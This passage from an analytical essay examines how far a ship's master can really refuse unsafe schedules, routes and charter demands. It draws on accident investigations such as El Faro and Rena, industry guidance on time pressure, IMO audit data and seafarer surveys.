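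Examining the problem before sailing could have caused only a short delay. The *Hoegh Osaka*'s chief officer took at most 44 minutes to enter the cargo figures and become concerned. If he had started when the final list arrived, he would have become concerned by about 8.15 p.m., some ten minutes after the ship actually sailed. He thought the ship needed another 300 tonnes of ballast, which the pump could have loaded in about 43 minutes. His ballast records were wrong, so a proper correction might have taken longer. But he was also supervising the ramp and the mooring lines, and nobody had set aside time for the calculation.

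In April 2007 the anchor-handling vessel *Bourbon Dolphin* capsized off Shetland while helping to move an oil rig's anchor chain, and eight people died. Professional Mariner's *Bourbon Dolphin report cites stability and safety practices* summarises the findings of a Norwegian government commission, which blamed the capsize on a series of unwise decisions aboard both the vessel and the rig, poor safety practices by the vessel's owner and the rig's personnel, and weaknesses in the vessel's design. The findings show that the danger in this shared operation did not originate on the vessel alone. They do not establish that anyone pressed its master to continue, so the case is weaker evidence about refusal than the other two.

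Optimisation software could ease or worsen the timing problem. A program that recalculated stability as each vehicle came aboard would have warned the *Hoegh Osaka*'s officers during the afternoon, if it had received the scanned weights and readings from working tank gauges. But a system that reserves the berth, pilot and dockworkers as soon as it calculates an arrival time makes other people depend on the plan sooner. Companies could reduce this risk by treating an arrival time as provisional until the master has had the information and time to check it. After an earlier accident on a container ship, MAIB similarly said that a master needs "the tools and the time" to satisfy himself that the planned cargo is safe.

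### The industry's own diagnosis

The Nautical Institute, an international body for maritime professionals, has published guides on time pressure for shipowners and for crews. Its guide for owners and managers, *Time pressures in the maritime industry*, distinguishes three kinds. Explicit pressure is an instruction with a deadline. Implicit pressure comes from signals about what the company really wants, such as bonuses or the way it usually treats a certain kind of request. Self-induced pressure comes from a person's own sense of how quickly a task should be done.

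One kind of pressure can turn into another as it passes down the ranks. The *Rena*'s master chose three o'clock himself, but the second mate received it as a target set by the master. The Institute describes masters who sense what the office wants and turn it into direct orders to their crew. *Time Pressure in Ship Operations* (2019), a discussion paper from the company MOAMS, adds that a manager who sets a deadline may be reacting to a bonus scheme that the crew know nothing about. A master who takes an objection to the person who sent the order may therefore not reach the source of the pressure.

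The owners' guide treats the master's authority as the last of four safeguards against pressure from a charter. The first is a risk assessment before the company accepts the charter. According to The Nautical Institute, this is a company's last chance to avoid an unsuitable cargo without compromising safety or suffering commercial consequences. Companies sometimes accept such a charter anyway because it pays well, and leave the technical staff and crew to take short cuts. The second safeguard, the safety management system, often does not cover the commercial department. The third, the designated person, may also be the operations manager who has to keep the charterer satisfied.

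Many masters are brought into decisions late. The Nautical Institute describes companies that give the master full authority in their written procedures but involve him only when it is time to carry out the task. Its crew guide, *Time Pressure in the Maritime Industry*, acknowledges that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions. The Institute argues that the company should deal with pressure that it creates or passes on before the master has to. MOAMS calls this making the shipowner a "circuit breaker" between the charterer and the ship.

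The Institute also advises owners to minimise direct communication between charterers and the crew, so that charterers have fewer chances to press the crew. Optimisation platforms often do the opposite by sending recommendations straight to the bridge and the master's responses straight back to the office. Direct contact helps when a storm is developing and the routing desk has the better forecast. The Institute's advice is easier to reconcile with these platforms if the owner sets the arrival targets and handles complaints about cost, while the master still receives weather information directly.

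MOAMS explains why a company may not notice that its schedules have become too tight. Early optimisation uses up spare time and staff without causing accidents, which encourages further optimisation until little slack is left and the risk rises suddenly. This resembles Rasmussen's account of drift, and the *Hoegh Osaka* accident fits this pattern fairly well. However, the paper offers no data on when the sudden rise occurs, and it presents its ideas as material for discussion.

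These publications are more persuasive about how pressure is passed on than about how often it causes accidents. The Institute lists the *Rena* as a prominent example of time pressure, alongside the *Titanic* and the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, but does not mention investigators' finding that the *Rena*'s master had created the pressure himself. It cites the *Hoegh Osaka* as an example of pressure to berth or leave a berth quickly, whereas MAIB puts more weight on a habit of sailing before calculating the ship's stability. MOAMS also includes the *El Faro*, a cargo ship whose loss involved other questions about the master's judgement.

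### Refusals leave no wreck

Accident reports provide almost no evidence of how often masters resist a bad plan. Suppose that 1,000 masters receive a dangerous plan in a year, and that one in 100 of those who follow it loses the ship. There will be about one wreck if 900 masters refuse, and about nine if only 100 do. In either case, every investigation will describe a master who followed the plan. Researchers could estimate how often masters refuse from the number of wrecks only if they also knew how many dangerous plans there had been and how risky they were.

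Investigators of the *Rena* partly overcame this problem by looking at voyages that had ended safely. Expert navigators for the maritime regulator reconstructed 30 of the ship's earlier voyages from its plans, charts and logbooks, and the Transport Accident Investigation Commission checked their work. The same master and second mate had been on board for most of these voyages. The crew had sometimes left the planned route to shorten the distance, and they usually fixed the ship's position once an hour, although the master's standing orders called for a fix every 10 to 15 minutes near the coast. The short cut at Astrolabe Reef was therefore part of a pattern rather than a single lapse under the stress of one night.

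This finding also weakens the case for blaming the three o'clock deadline. If the crew took shortcuts just as often when they had plenty of time, habit would explain the shortcuts better than the tidal deadline does. But the Commission did not compare hurried voyages with unhurried ones. The records were incomplete, and some of the deviations may have had good reasons, such as avoiding other ships. The same ship, later wrecked, made all 30 voyages, so they cannot represent ships whose officers kept to the plan or refused an unrealistic schedule.

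The Nautical Institute warns that implicit pressure seldom shows up in an investigation, so a finding of no outside pressure does not settle the matter. A bridge recorder can capture a conversation about a pilot, but not a master's memory of what happened the last time he arrived late. Still, treating every such finding as a sign of hidden pressure would be a mistake, because no evidence could then count against the theory. For the *Rena*, the best-supported conclusion remains that the pressure to hurry came from the master and his officers themselves.

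Researchers could test the effect of deadlines without waiting for more accidents. Large ships broadcast their positions by radio, and the Commission used those signals to trace the *Rena*'s final hours. The same data, which also cover the many ships that arrived safely, could show whether ships pass closer to reefs and shoals when a pilot's time window is about to close than similar ships with hours to spare. If they do, schedules influence their routes, whether or not anyone ordered the crews to hurry.

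## The loss of the cargo ship El Faro, and accidents caused by the master's own judgement

The *Rena*'s officers set their own deadline. In 2015 the master of the American cargo ship *El Faro* made a worse mistake of his own by keeping to a route that led into a hurricane. The ship sank off the Bahamas on 1 October, killing all 33 people on board. Ten months later a remotely operated vehicle recovered the ship's voyage recorder from a depth of about 4,650 metres. The recorder held 26 hours of data, including what the officers told the master and what they told each other after he had left the bridge.

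The main account is *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. A US Coast Guard board used the same evidence but drew its own conclusions in *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017).

TOTE Maritime Puerto Rico owned El Faro and ran a weekly cargo service, and a sister company, TOTE Services, operated and crewed the ship. There was no time charterer who might have claimed compensation for a detour, and the contracts with cargo customers contained no financial penalties for late delivery.

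### The route towards Hurricane Joaquin

*El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, on the evening of 29 September for San Juan, Puerto Rico, 1,100 nautical miles away. Joaquin was still a tropical storm, but the US National Hurricane Center had warned that it could become a hurricane the next day. The master, Michael Davidson, told an off-duty officer by text message that he would take the usual straight route east of the Bahamas, because forecasts showed the storm staying to the north. The officer reminded him of the passages through the islands.

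Davidson knew a safer route. A month earlier he had avoided Tropical Storm Erika by following the Florida coast and then the Old Bahama Channel, north of Cuba. The detour added 160 nautical miles, or eight hours at 20 knots. At the $20,000 a day used in the earlier examples, the extra time would cost about $6,700. The NTSB put the damage from the sinking at $36 million, so counting only time, the detour would have been worth taking if it cut the chance of sinking by more than about one in 5,400. Including fuel costs would raise that threshold, and counting the lives on board would lower it a great deal.

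This time he made smaller changes. At 6.24 a.m. on 30 September he and the chief mate turned the ship seven degrees to the south, which he called a "good little diversion". He expected to pass 65 nautical miles south of the hurricane's eye. At about 7 p.m. they turned another ten degrees south. But Joaquin kept moving south-west instead of turning north, and the US Coast Guard concluded that the master had steered the ship almost directly towards the storm by deviating south.

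The forecasts were unusually poor. Two days before the sinking, the official forecast of Joaquin's position was wrong by 180 nautical miles, compared with an average error of 77 over the previous five years. The NTSB accepted that leaving port was reasonable, because the master, Davidson, could still avoid the storm later. He had several chances to do so. On the morning of the 30th, the captain of a sister ship emailed him about a gust of 100 knots, measured relative to the moving ship. That afternoon, a Coast Guard aircraft twice broadcast a hurricane warning. A seaman also asked that afternoon whether they might turn around, and Davidson told him they would not. At about 6.30 p.m., *El Faro* was still only 60 nautical miles from the Northeast Providence Channel, which led to sheltered water, and 180 from the centre of the storm.

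### Old storm positions on a clear map

The ship carried the Bon Voyage System (BVS), which its supplier, Applied Weather Technology, marketed as a voyage optimisation system. According to the NTSB, the master and chief mate used it as a weather map and plotted the course themselves. The program therefore did not propose the fatal route, but it showed them out-of-date information about the storm.

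The Hurricane Center's advisories reached the bridge by satellite within minutes, as text with coordinates that an officer had to plot by hand. BVS showed the same information on a coloured map, but about six hours later. The supplier emailed each file only to the master, who had to download it in his office and forward it to the bridge. On the morning of 30 September, a fault made the supplier resend the previous storm data, so when the master made his first change of course, his map was more than 13 hours old.

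| Advisory issued | Arrived on the bridge as text | Master downloaded it as a map | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 10.53 a.m. | 10.56 a.m. | 5.47 p.m. | Nearly 7 hours |
| 30 September, 4.49 p.m. | 4.54 p.m. | 4.45 a.m. the next day | Nearly 12 hours |
| 30 September, 10.49 p.m. | 10.53 p.m. | 6.09 a.m. the next day | Just over 7 hours |

The supplier caused about half of the 12-hour gap, and the master caused the rest by not downloading the file until morning, though it had arrived at 11.04 p.m.

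These delays mattered because the forecasts were improving. The last map Davidson downloaded before leaving the bridge for the night used the 10.53 a.m. advisory. That advisory's forecast of the storm's position at 8 a.m. the next day, shortly after the ship sank, was off by 62 nautical miles, almost the distance he meant to keep from the eye. The text advisory that arrived at 10.53 p.m. was off by only 25 nautical miles for the same time.

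At about 5 a.m. the map showed the storm to the north-west, with the ship leaving it behind, while the text placed the storm directly to the east, with the ship heading towards it. Davidson noticed the conflict, but compared it to having five GPS receivers that give five different positions. The NTSB thought he most likely did not realise that the text was newer.

Applied Weather Technology also offered storm updates half an hour after each main file, but *El Faro* had not requested them. TOTE gave its officers no formal training in the program, and even the investigators found the manual confusing at times. They still concluded that the ship was receiving enough weather information for the master to choose his route, and the text alone would have been enough if he had used it.

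A modern routing platform with a constant internet connection would remove most of this delay, but masters would still tend to trust the source that is easiest to read. A master's legal right to reject any route is of little use if he is wrong about where the storm is.

### Three calls to the master's cabin

Davidson left the bridge at about 8 p.m., telling the third mate to call him with any concerns. The third mate called at 11.05 p.m. to report that the storm was moving towards their track. He called again eight minutes later, having worked out that at 4 a.m. the ship would be 22 nautical miles from the centre, with winds of 100 knots. He suggested turning south at 2 a.m. Davidson thought they would be south of the storm by then and kept to the plan. The third mate told the seaman on watch that he trusted the master, but that being so close to such winds "doesn't even sound right".

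At 1.20 a.m. the second mate woke Davidson and proposed going south through the islands to reach the Old Bahama Channel. He told her to stay on the planned course. He did not come to the bridge until shortly after 4 a.m.

Both mates understood the storm's position better than the master did, but by then their alternatives also carried some danger. The second mate had described the water to the south as shallow, with no "wiggle room", and the ship would have entered it at night. A detour that afternoon would have been much easier.

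The NTSB's members voted three to one to adopt a finding that the mates might have improved the master's awareness by being more assertive. The mates had spoken in hints and suggestions, which a NASA study of airline crews had found were unlikely to change senior crew members' minds. T. Bella Dinh-Zarr dissented, arguing that calling a master's cabin in the middle of the night already signals urgency at sea, and that three calls should have brought him to the bridge whatever words the mates used. An investigator who had once commanded the same ship said that a master would normally come up after such a call.

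The dissent is more convincing. The third mate opened politely, but he gave the master a time, a distance and a wind speed, and blunter language would have added no facts. However, the majority found only that assertiveness might have helped, which is possible. The mates could only try to persuade the master, who had the authority to reject their advice, and they risked disciplinary action if they defied him.

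### Notice or a request for permission

At 1.12 p.m. on 30 September, Davidson emailed the company's designated person ashore and copied in other managers. He gave the hurricane's position and said he would pass about 65 nautical miles south of the eye. Under the heading "QUESTION", he wrote that he would like to use the Old Bahama Channel on the voyage home and would wait for a reply. A company official authorised the route at 3.46 p.m.

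Davidson called this a "professional courtesy" in the email and to his officers. The chief mate expected the office to answer that the decision was the master's. Philip Morrell, an executive of the operator, later testified that the captain had "total responsibility" for safety, the time of sailing and the route (Insurance Journal, 2016). Members of the Coast Guard panel questioned this claim.

The wording of the email, however, suggests that the master was asking for permission, as does his later remark to the second mate that he was waiting for confirmation from the office. During Tropical Storm Erika he had written that the ship "will transit" the same channel, and the managers had just acknowledged it. The NTSB described the later email as a request for permission, and the Press Herald, reporting from the Coast Guard hearing, also wrote that he had asked whether he could take the slower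 route.

The master's email was in practice a request, whatever he called it. TOTE's safety management system required masters to tell the office about changes of course for bad weather, so he would have had to send some message anyway. But he would not have needed to wait for an answer if he were only giving notice. The email is therefore some evidence that he felt less free to order a 160-mile detour than the company's account of his authority implied.

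His question is weak evidence that this feeling caused the sinking. He was asking about a voyage that would start days later, so he had time to wait for an answer. On the outward voyage he changed course several times without asking anyone. The company agreed to his request within three hours, so the exchange gives no reason to think that managers would have refused a detour on the way out. The NTSB suggested a simpler reason why he asked only about the return. The northbound schedule had spare time, while customers in Puerto Rico expected the southbound cargo on time.

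In one email, the master told the managers that he planned to pass 65 nautical miles from a hurricane and asked them about the return voyage. They answered his question but did not ask about the plan.

### Company pressure, job prospects and shore support

The NTSB found "no direct evidence" that TOTE had pressed the master, Davidson, about the schedule, but added that "inherent pressure could have influenced" his decision to continue. Off-duty crew and shore staff testified that the company did not press crews over arrival times. But its website promised delivery "On time, every time", and TOTE recorded whether ships arrived within two hours of the expected time. Davidson had done so on 90% of his arrivals at San Juan. TOTE told investigators that its crews did not know about these records. The bridge recording contains ten conversations about the arrival time, and in one Davidson complained,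 "We're getting killed with this speed."

Davidson's job was also uncertain. TOTE was bringing in two new ships and had initially chosen none of its serving captains to command them. After he complained to his union, managers interviewed him on 4 August 2015 and decided to offer him a place. They delayed telling him after hearing a second-hand allegation that he had failed to enforce the company's alcohol policy. A week before the sinking, he wrote to a relative that he still did not know whether he would get the job. On the last voyage, the chief mate described himself as "in line for the choppin' block", and Davidson replied, "Same here." One TOTE manager told investigators that the company had planned to keep Davidson on *El Faro* when the ship moved to the Alaska trade, but the vice president of marine operations did not believe he would have stayed on as master.

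The NTSB considered whether hopes of the new job might have made him accept more risk, but could not determine whether they had. There is some reason for caution about this explanation, because he was already waiting for an answer in late August, when he announced the Erika detour without asking. The longer wait may have worn him down by late September, but job insecurity alone does not explain why he treated the two storms differently.

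The NTSB offered other explanations. Davidson expected the storm to turn north, and may have noticed only the information that agreed with this. He had also survived severe storms in the North Atlantic and compared Joaquin with weather in Alaska, so he may have come to regard such risks as normal. In the earlier calculation of when a detour is worthwhile for the master, fear of dismissal makes turning away less attractive, while overconfidence and an old weather map make an accident seem less likely. Protection against dismissal would address only the fear, and the recording contains much more evidence of the overconfidence and the old map.

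The NTSB was firmer about the lack of support from shore. It found that TOTE had not monitored the ship's position relative to the storm, assessed the risk or helped the master to avoid the storm. After a reorganisation in 2012 and 2013, the company's commercial fleet no longer had port captains, who oversee ships' daily operations from ashore. The director of marine safety testified that nobody formally oversaw navigation and that the company relied on its captains for this. The designated person was a qualified captain, but had too many other duties. He had asked Davidson for daily updates on his plans during Erika, but sent no such request during Joaquin.

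The company had also left the ship without a working wind gauge for two to three months, according to a second mate who had recently left it. With a working gauge, the officers could have judged the direction of the storm's centre themselves and resolved the conflict between the map and the text.

The NTSB surveyed nine other companies with similar ships, routes or weather. All nine gave their masters a weather routing service, and eight discussed the weather with them. TOTE's arrangement left El Faro's master without a well-informed colleague ashore who might have disagreed with him, although it looked like complete trust in his authority.

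The Coast Guard board reached similar conclusions. According to PassageMaker, it found that TOTE failed to give its ships nautical support from ashore, and that neither the company nor the master adequately identified the risk of heavy weather before departure. The board also found that Davidson had failed to carry out his duties as captain, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. Its chairman told reporters that the Coast Guard would have tried to revoke Davidson's licence had he survived, according to Claims Journal's *Coast Guard Report Points to Captain Errors as Cause of El Faro* (2017). Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the executive's testimony about total responsibility better than the findings of the investigators, who blamed the company as well as the master.

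### When the master is the one taking the risk

Giving Davidson more authority would not have saved *El Faro*, because he already had the power to turn away and nobody ashore had told him to keep going. He used the same power to overrule two officers who had newer information. If the company had employed someone to watch the storm and order a detour, he could have rejected that order too under a strong reading of the master's overriding authority.

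The ore carrier *Stellar Banner* is a second example. On 25 February 2020 it left Ponta da Madeira in Brazil for China with nearly 295,000 tonnes of iron ore. According to gCaptain's summary of the investigation by the Marshall Islands, where the ship was registered, the master left the marked channel and passed within a mile of a 20-metre shoal, in an area with limited hydrographic information. The ship struck the bottom and began to flood. Salvors later removed about half the cargo and refloated the ship, but it was beyond economic repair, and in June they sank it in deep water with the rest of the ore.

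The master told investigators that he had left the channel because high tide had passed and the water outside it was deeper. He did not explain this to the third officer, who did not ask. The Marshall Islands investigators also faulted the operating company, whose watchkeeping procedures did not set clear expectations.

Davidson thought his turns south were taking *El Faro* further from danger, and the *Stellar Banner*'s master thought he was heading for deeper water. Both could have described their decisions as precautions, but neither had tested his decision against better information or a colleague's objection.

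### The Dutch and New Zealand reports

In 2022 the Dutch Safety Board and investigators in New Zealand drew opposite lessons about authority on board. Captain Ruairidh MacAulay replied to both in a letter, *As shipmasters shoulder responsibility, they should have final authority* (2022), to the magazine of Nautilus International, a union for maritime professionals. By his account, the New Zealand investigators wanted the master to have overriding authority in an emergency, while the Dutch board accepted that the master has final responsibility but proposed that others should sometimes be able to oblige him to follow proper advice from the owner.

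MacAulay asks who would decide whether the advice is proper. He argues that whoever can compel a decision must also take responsibility for it, and that the Dutch proposal conflicts with the ISM Code. In his experience, owners are far more likely to propose something unsafe than masters are to ignore good advice. He prefers the existing arrangement, in which the owner gives instructions and the master may override unsafe ones, because each can then correct the other.

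His point about responsibility is strong, because it would be unfair to let an owner dictate a route and then hold the master responsible for the result. His claim about how often each side is wrong rests on one career, and the letter does not describe either accident, so we cannot tell from it whether the Dutch master had rejected good advice. The loss of *El Faro* also shows a gap in the arrangement he defends, which lets the master correct an owner who proposes something dangerous but depends on the owner paying attention and being willing to object when the dangerous proposal is the master's.

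### The power to choose caution and the power to take risks

These cases support treating a master's cautious decisions differently from risky ones. Cautious decisions include waiting, slowing down, turning back, seeking shelter or keeping further from a hazard. A decision is risky if the master accepts less distance, less depth or worse weather than the plan, the company's limits or the other officers would allow. The master's own belief is not a reliable test, since both Davidson and the *Stellar Banner*'s master believed they were being careful.

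A better test is what happens if the master has misread the situation. If Davidson had taken the Old Bahama Channel and Joaquin had then turned north, the company would have lost about eight hours. He stayed outside the islands, the storm did not turn, and everyone on board died. The master's power to choose caution therefore needs protection even when the master may be wrong, but a master who wants to take a risk should first get a second opinion.

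SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects only decisions that the master judges necessary for safety or the marine environment. A manager who had ordered *El Faro* into the Old Bahama Channel would probably not have broken this rule, unless Davidson, the ship's master, had judged the channel itself to be unsafe. Section 5.2 of the ISM Code has no such limit, so a master could cite it when rejecting a call for more caution.

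NTSB describes an airline rule that works only in favour of caution. If a first officer asks to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt, the captain does so without argument and nobody is penalised. Ships cannot copy this exactly, because a go-around is routine and brief, while a sudden turn at night may take a ship into shallow water, as the second mate's route could have done. A more modest rule would require the master to come to the bridge and plot the newest storm position whenever an officer asks for more distance from the storm. On *El Faro*, Davidson would then have seen the 10.53 p.m. advisory with about five hours to act before the worst of the storm.

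Routing software could apply the same principle. A master could lower the wave limit from six metres to four alone, but would need a second qualified person, looking at the same forecast, to agree before raising it to seven. Staff ashore could ask for a wider berth around a storm but could not order a narrower one. Because either side could insist on the safer course but not impose a more dangerous one, this partly answers MacAulay's question about who judges the advice, though it would not settle who pays.

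The principle fails when every option is dangerous or there is no time to consult. After the *Stellar Banner* began to flood faster than the pumps could clear the water, its master moved it to shallower water and deliberately ran it aground. That would ordinarily be reckless, but here it kept the ship from sinking in deeper water. The case for leaving the decision to the master alone is strongest in such an emergency, because someone has to accept a serious risk quickly.

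## Surveys, interviews and inspection records

Most masters never appear in an accident report or an arbitration. To find out whether they can use their authority, researchers have to ask them or study what auditors and inspectors record on ordinary ships. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024) does both. The IMO secretariat commissioned it from a panel of four experts, two of them master mariners. The conclusions are the panel's own and do not bind IMO or its member governments.

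### A "grey area" with two meanings

The panel held 30 interviews in April and May 2024. Thirteen were with shipping companies or their associations, seven with flag States, four with port inspection authorities and three with seafarers' organisations. Some interviewees said the master's authority was unclear and needed a better definition, while a few thought it was clear. Some also said that the ISM Code gave masters too little protection.

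People who wanted a better definition of the master's authority disagreed about what it should be. A company interviewee thought that some masters decide for themselves how far their authority extends, and a seafarers' representative said that "some people think that they have a bit more authority than that". Another company interviewee said that office administrators had "completely diluted" the authority without realising how influential their messages are. A more precise rule could therefore either narrow or strengthen the master's authority.

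The panel also drew on an online survey that 1,501 serving seafarers answered between October 2023 and January 2024. One open question was about which parts of the Code needed improvement. Only 273 seafarers answered it, a third of them masters, and only seven of the 273 mentioned the master's authority. Some said that commercial pressure could override it, or that masters who used it needed protection from "negative repercussions". One wrote that "Masters Authority is only on paper" and that a manager ashore always steered the ship.

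Seven out of 273 is 2.6%, but this doesn't measure how many masters work under pressure, because the question was about the Code, and a master whose trouble is with his employer may have no complaint about the Code's wording. Respondents also had to raise the subject unprompted. Still, people with grievances are probably more likely to answer such a question, and even they mentioned authority far less often than excessive paperwork (about 75 people) or official minimum crew sizes that are too small for the work (37).

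Those two complaints may also affect the veto, because a master who spends the day on forms has less time to examine a route. One company interviewee said masters now receive so many emails that they could use a secretary to avoid sitting in front of a screen all day. The survey did not ask whether paperwork leads masters to skip route checks, but many more respondents described overload than interference from ashore.

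### What auditors and inspectors recorded

Most flag States delegate their safety audits to recognised organisations, usually classification societies, which also certify a ship's structure and machinery. Five of these organisations and one flag State told IMO's panel which section of the Code each audit failure fell under. The panel added port inspection records from the Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among 22 authorities in the Asia-Pacific. Section 5 of the Code covers the master's responsibility and authority.

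| Record | All failings under the Code | Section 5 (master) | Section 10 (maintenance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits, five organisations, 2019–2023 | 5,652 | 127 (2.2%) | 21.8% |
| Ship audits, five organisations, 2019–2023 | 25,166 | 574 (2.3%) | 31.6% |
| Company audits, one flag State, 2019–2023 | 1,113 | 12 (1.1%) | 27.3% |
| Ship audits, one flag State, 2019–2023 | 2,688 | 41 (1.5%) | 35.3% |
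| Port inspections, Tokyo agreement, 2013–2023 | 19,195 | 361 (1.9%) | 22.9% |

These percentages are shares of failings, not of ships. If auditors found twice as many maintenance faults, the share for section 5 would fall even if nothing changed for masters.

Section 5 also covers matters other than the veto. Its first paragraph requires the company to document the master's duties, such as motivating the crew and reviewing the safety management system, and only paragraph 5.2 concerns overriding authority. Three of the organisations broke their figures down by paragraph. In five years they carried out 41,156 ship audits and recorded 15,430 failings, five of them under paragraph 5.2. Another seven were recorded under section 5 with no paragraph given, so at most 12 concerned overriding authority, or about one for every 3,400 ship audits. The same organisations recorded no failings under paragraph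 5.2 in their company audits, and the flag State's data show none in any audit.

In the port records, inspectors recorded 74 failings concerning the master's authority in 2013 and 6 in 2023. The fall may have little to do with masters, because inspectors recorded fewer failings under the Code in general and since 2022 have put many of them under a new heading for faults that involve several sections.

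Without a separate estimate of how often auditors notice the problem, five citations in 41,156 audits cannot show how many ships have masters who cannot use their authority. Auditors would record about five cases if the problem affected one ship in ten and they noticed one case in 800, or if it affected one ship in a thousand and they noticed one case in eight.

### Why an audit can miss weakened authority

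The panel noticed that interviewees and seafarers complained about the master's authority, but auditors seldom recorded a failing. It suggested that such problems "might be hard to identify in verification audits and inspections". It did not explain why at that point, but evidence elsewhere in the study suggests several reasons.

Paragraph 5.2 requires a clear statement of the master's authority, which an auditor can find in the manual within minutes. Finding out whether the master can use that authority is much harder, because a master who gave way to pressure leaves no refusal to examine. IMO's panel cites earlier research by Batalden and Sydnes, who interviewed 18 people in the industry and found that auditors mainly inspected documents. The auditors also worked while the ship was at berth, so they did not see decisions made at sea, such as whether to sail around a storm.

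Masters also have reasons to keep quiet. A recognised organisation told the panel that some companies set a target of no audit failings, and that masters under this pressure resist every finding. A master who complained about interference would be reporting his employer to an auditor whom the employer pays. Nearly all the groups the panel interviewed saw a risk of conflict of interest in that arrangement.

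The ship's records may not fill the gap. In the Seafarers' Trust's *Culture of Adjustment*, 17 of the 20 seafarers asked why crews falsify their hours of rest said that crews were too small. Participants thought crews could adjust any record, including risk assessments and even the official logbook, and fear of sanctions from shore managers was one of the reasons. This is good evidence that auditors should not take rest records at face value, but only indirect evidence about the reliability of a log entry explaining why a master kept to a route.

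In other cases the cause of the problem is outside the audited company. One recognised organisation gave the example of a crew that cannot get enough rest because of a charter clause. The company cannot remove the clause, so it chooses a simpler remedy that does not stop the problem from recurring. A time charterer's routing orders raise the same difficulty, because the audit does not cover the charterer.

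Auditors can detect many other weaknesses, though. The panel analysed 65 accident reports that mentioned safety management and judged that an inspection could have found the weakness beforehand in 37 of them, and perhaps in another 13. Typical faults were missing risk assessments and procedures that the crew did not follow. On one ship, the master's standing orders required officers to slow down when necessary but also to keep to the timetable, and the analyst thought an auditor should have noticed the contradiction. An auditor has little chance of finding such a conflict when it is not in writing and the master merely knows that the office dislikes late arrivals.

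These judgements probably overstate how effective inspection is, because the analysts already knew what had gone wrong. An auditor inspecting the ship before the accident would have had to pick out the same fault from everything else on board.

An auditor could test the veto more directly by asking for the messages between ship and office around the last few storms, then talking to the master without a manager present. Routing platforms' records of rejected routes would make this easier.

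### What officers do with an instruction they think unsafe

Researchers at Cardiff University's Seafarers International Research Centre asked officers about the office more directly. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) draws on 303 interviews with navigating officers and engineers on cargo ships, using vignettes, or short descriptions of real situations. Vignettes let officers discuss risky decisions without confessing to any, but people may answer more bravely or more cynically than they would act with a manager on the telephone.

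*Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019), an article published by a federation of maritime unions, gives the fullest description of the officers' responses for general readers. It covers the centre's wider research, which included nine voyages with researchers on board, 400 interviews and about 2,500 questionnaires. In one case, managers ashore resisted a master's request to change course to avoid a typhoon. In another, they questioned a chief engineer's request for new parts.

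Linington reports three defensive responses to such conflicts. Some officers would follow an instruction they believed was unsafe, but demand it in writing. Some would delay while waiting for the office to decide. Others would act without approval, expecting to face the consequences. Only this last group would be using the veto. Linington does not report how many officers chose each response.

Asking for a written order makes sense for an officer who expects blame. In the earlier calculation, a detour was worthwhile for the master only if the chance of an accident was above 0.16%. Suppose a written order would halve his own loss in an accident by protecting him from prosecution and saving his career. The threshold would then double to 0.32%, so he would accept more danger for both himself and the crew.

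Asking for the order in writing may also make a manager reconsider, since a written instruction to sail into a typhoon would be strong evidence of a breach of SOLAS. But the master should not rely too much on the document, because an investigator could still ask why he obeyed.

Delay is the response closest to what Sampson and colleagues call "organisational paralysis". Officers who do not trust the office and fear punishment for a wrong decision hesitate to make any decision. The companies brought in detailed rules and sanctions to improve efficiency, but the resulting hesitation reduces it. Delay at sea can also remove safer options. *El Faro*'s managers took two hours and 34 minutes to authorise the return route the master had asked about. In that time a ship at 20 knots covers about 51 nautical miles, which could take it past the last sheltered channel before a storm.

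Some of this paralysis may have a less sinister explanation, since a master who waits for the office may be waiting for a better forecast or technical advice. The important point is whether he feels free to act if no answer comes. Linington quotes the researchers on senior officers who await the next instruction "rather than exercising their own discretion" and fear dismissal if they disagree with a manager.

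Almost a third of respondents said that shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the best interests of the ship. These figures, which probably come from the questionnaires, are far higher than the seven comments in the survey that IMO's panel used would suggest. Eighteen percent of that survey's 1,501 respondents would be about 270 people, almost as many as answered its open question at all. The difference is mostly due to what the researchers asked, because people report an experience more readily when asked about it directly than when they have to think of it themselves.

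The Cardiff percentages are better evidence that interference is common, but they don't measure how often safety decisions were blocked. The best interests of the crew could include shore leave or better food, and a respondent might answer yes because of a single incident in a long career. A narrower question for masters would be whether, in the past year, anyone ashore had opposed a change of route or speed that the master thought necessary for safety, and what the master did next.

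The distrust is mutual. Barely a third of the seafarers said they always told shore staff the whole truth about the situation on board, and some covered up for colleagues even after an oil spill. Managers who know this have some reason to question a master's account of the weather, which may in turn encourage the master to say less.

### A charter that fixed the berthing side

Some pressure on masters comes from the charter contract. *Who's in Command?* was published by CHIRP, a British programme that publishes safety concerns without naming the people who raise them. The report is undated but probably comes from the early 2000s, since it calls the *Hill Harmony* ruling recent. The anonymous reporter described charters that required short-sea ships to berth with the starboard side against the quay, whatever the wind, tide or current. Ships had been damaged attempting this. A master who asked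 for extra tugs faced "an inquisition", and the charter provided for the removal of masters who did not comply.

A term like this fixes part of the ship's handling before anyone knows the weather. It may have a sound commercial reason, such as the position of a ramp or a crane, and it would do no harm in calm conditions. In a strong crosswind, though, the master has to choose between a dangerous manoeuvre and a breach of the charterer's instructions. He faces the same kind of choice when software has fixed an arrival time that he can meet only by going through a storm.

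Tony Goldsmith, a London lawyer whom CHIRP asked to comment, thought that the master did not have to carry out a manoeuvre he considered dangerous, even if the charter required it. A customer who hires the ship for a single voyage has no general right to give it orders. Goldsmith added that owners could refuse such a clause, "save that someone else may snap up the fixture instead" (a fixture is an agreed charter).

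Goldsmith explained that voyage charters give the charterer no right to call for a change of officers. If the reporter described the clauses correctly, they also went further on removal than the usual complaints clause in a time charter. Goldsmith expected a good owner to support the master but was sure that many owners would not.

This single anonymous report is detailed enough to be credible, so the practice probably exists. The report cannot show how common the practice was, even though the reporter wrote of "numerous instances", because nobody knows how many short-sea charters lacked such a clause or how many masters refused without losing their jobs. CHIRP does not reproduce the wording of the charters. A review of a broker's files could show how common the clauses were with fairly little work, since they are in writing, unlike the pressure that most seafarers describe.

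### Monitoring from shore

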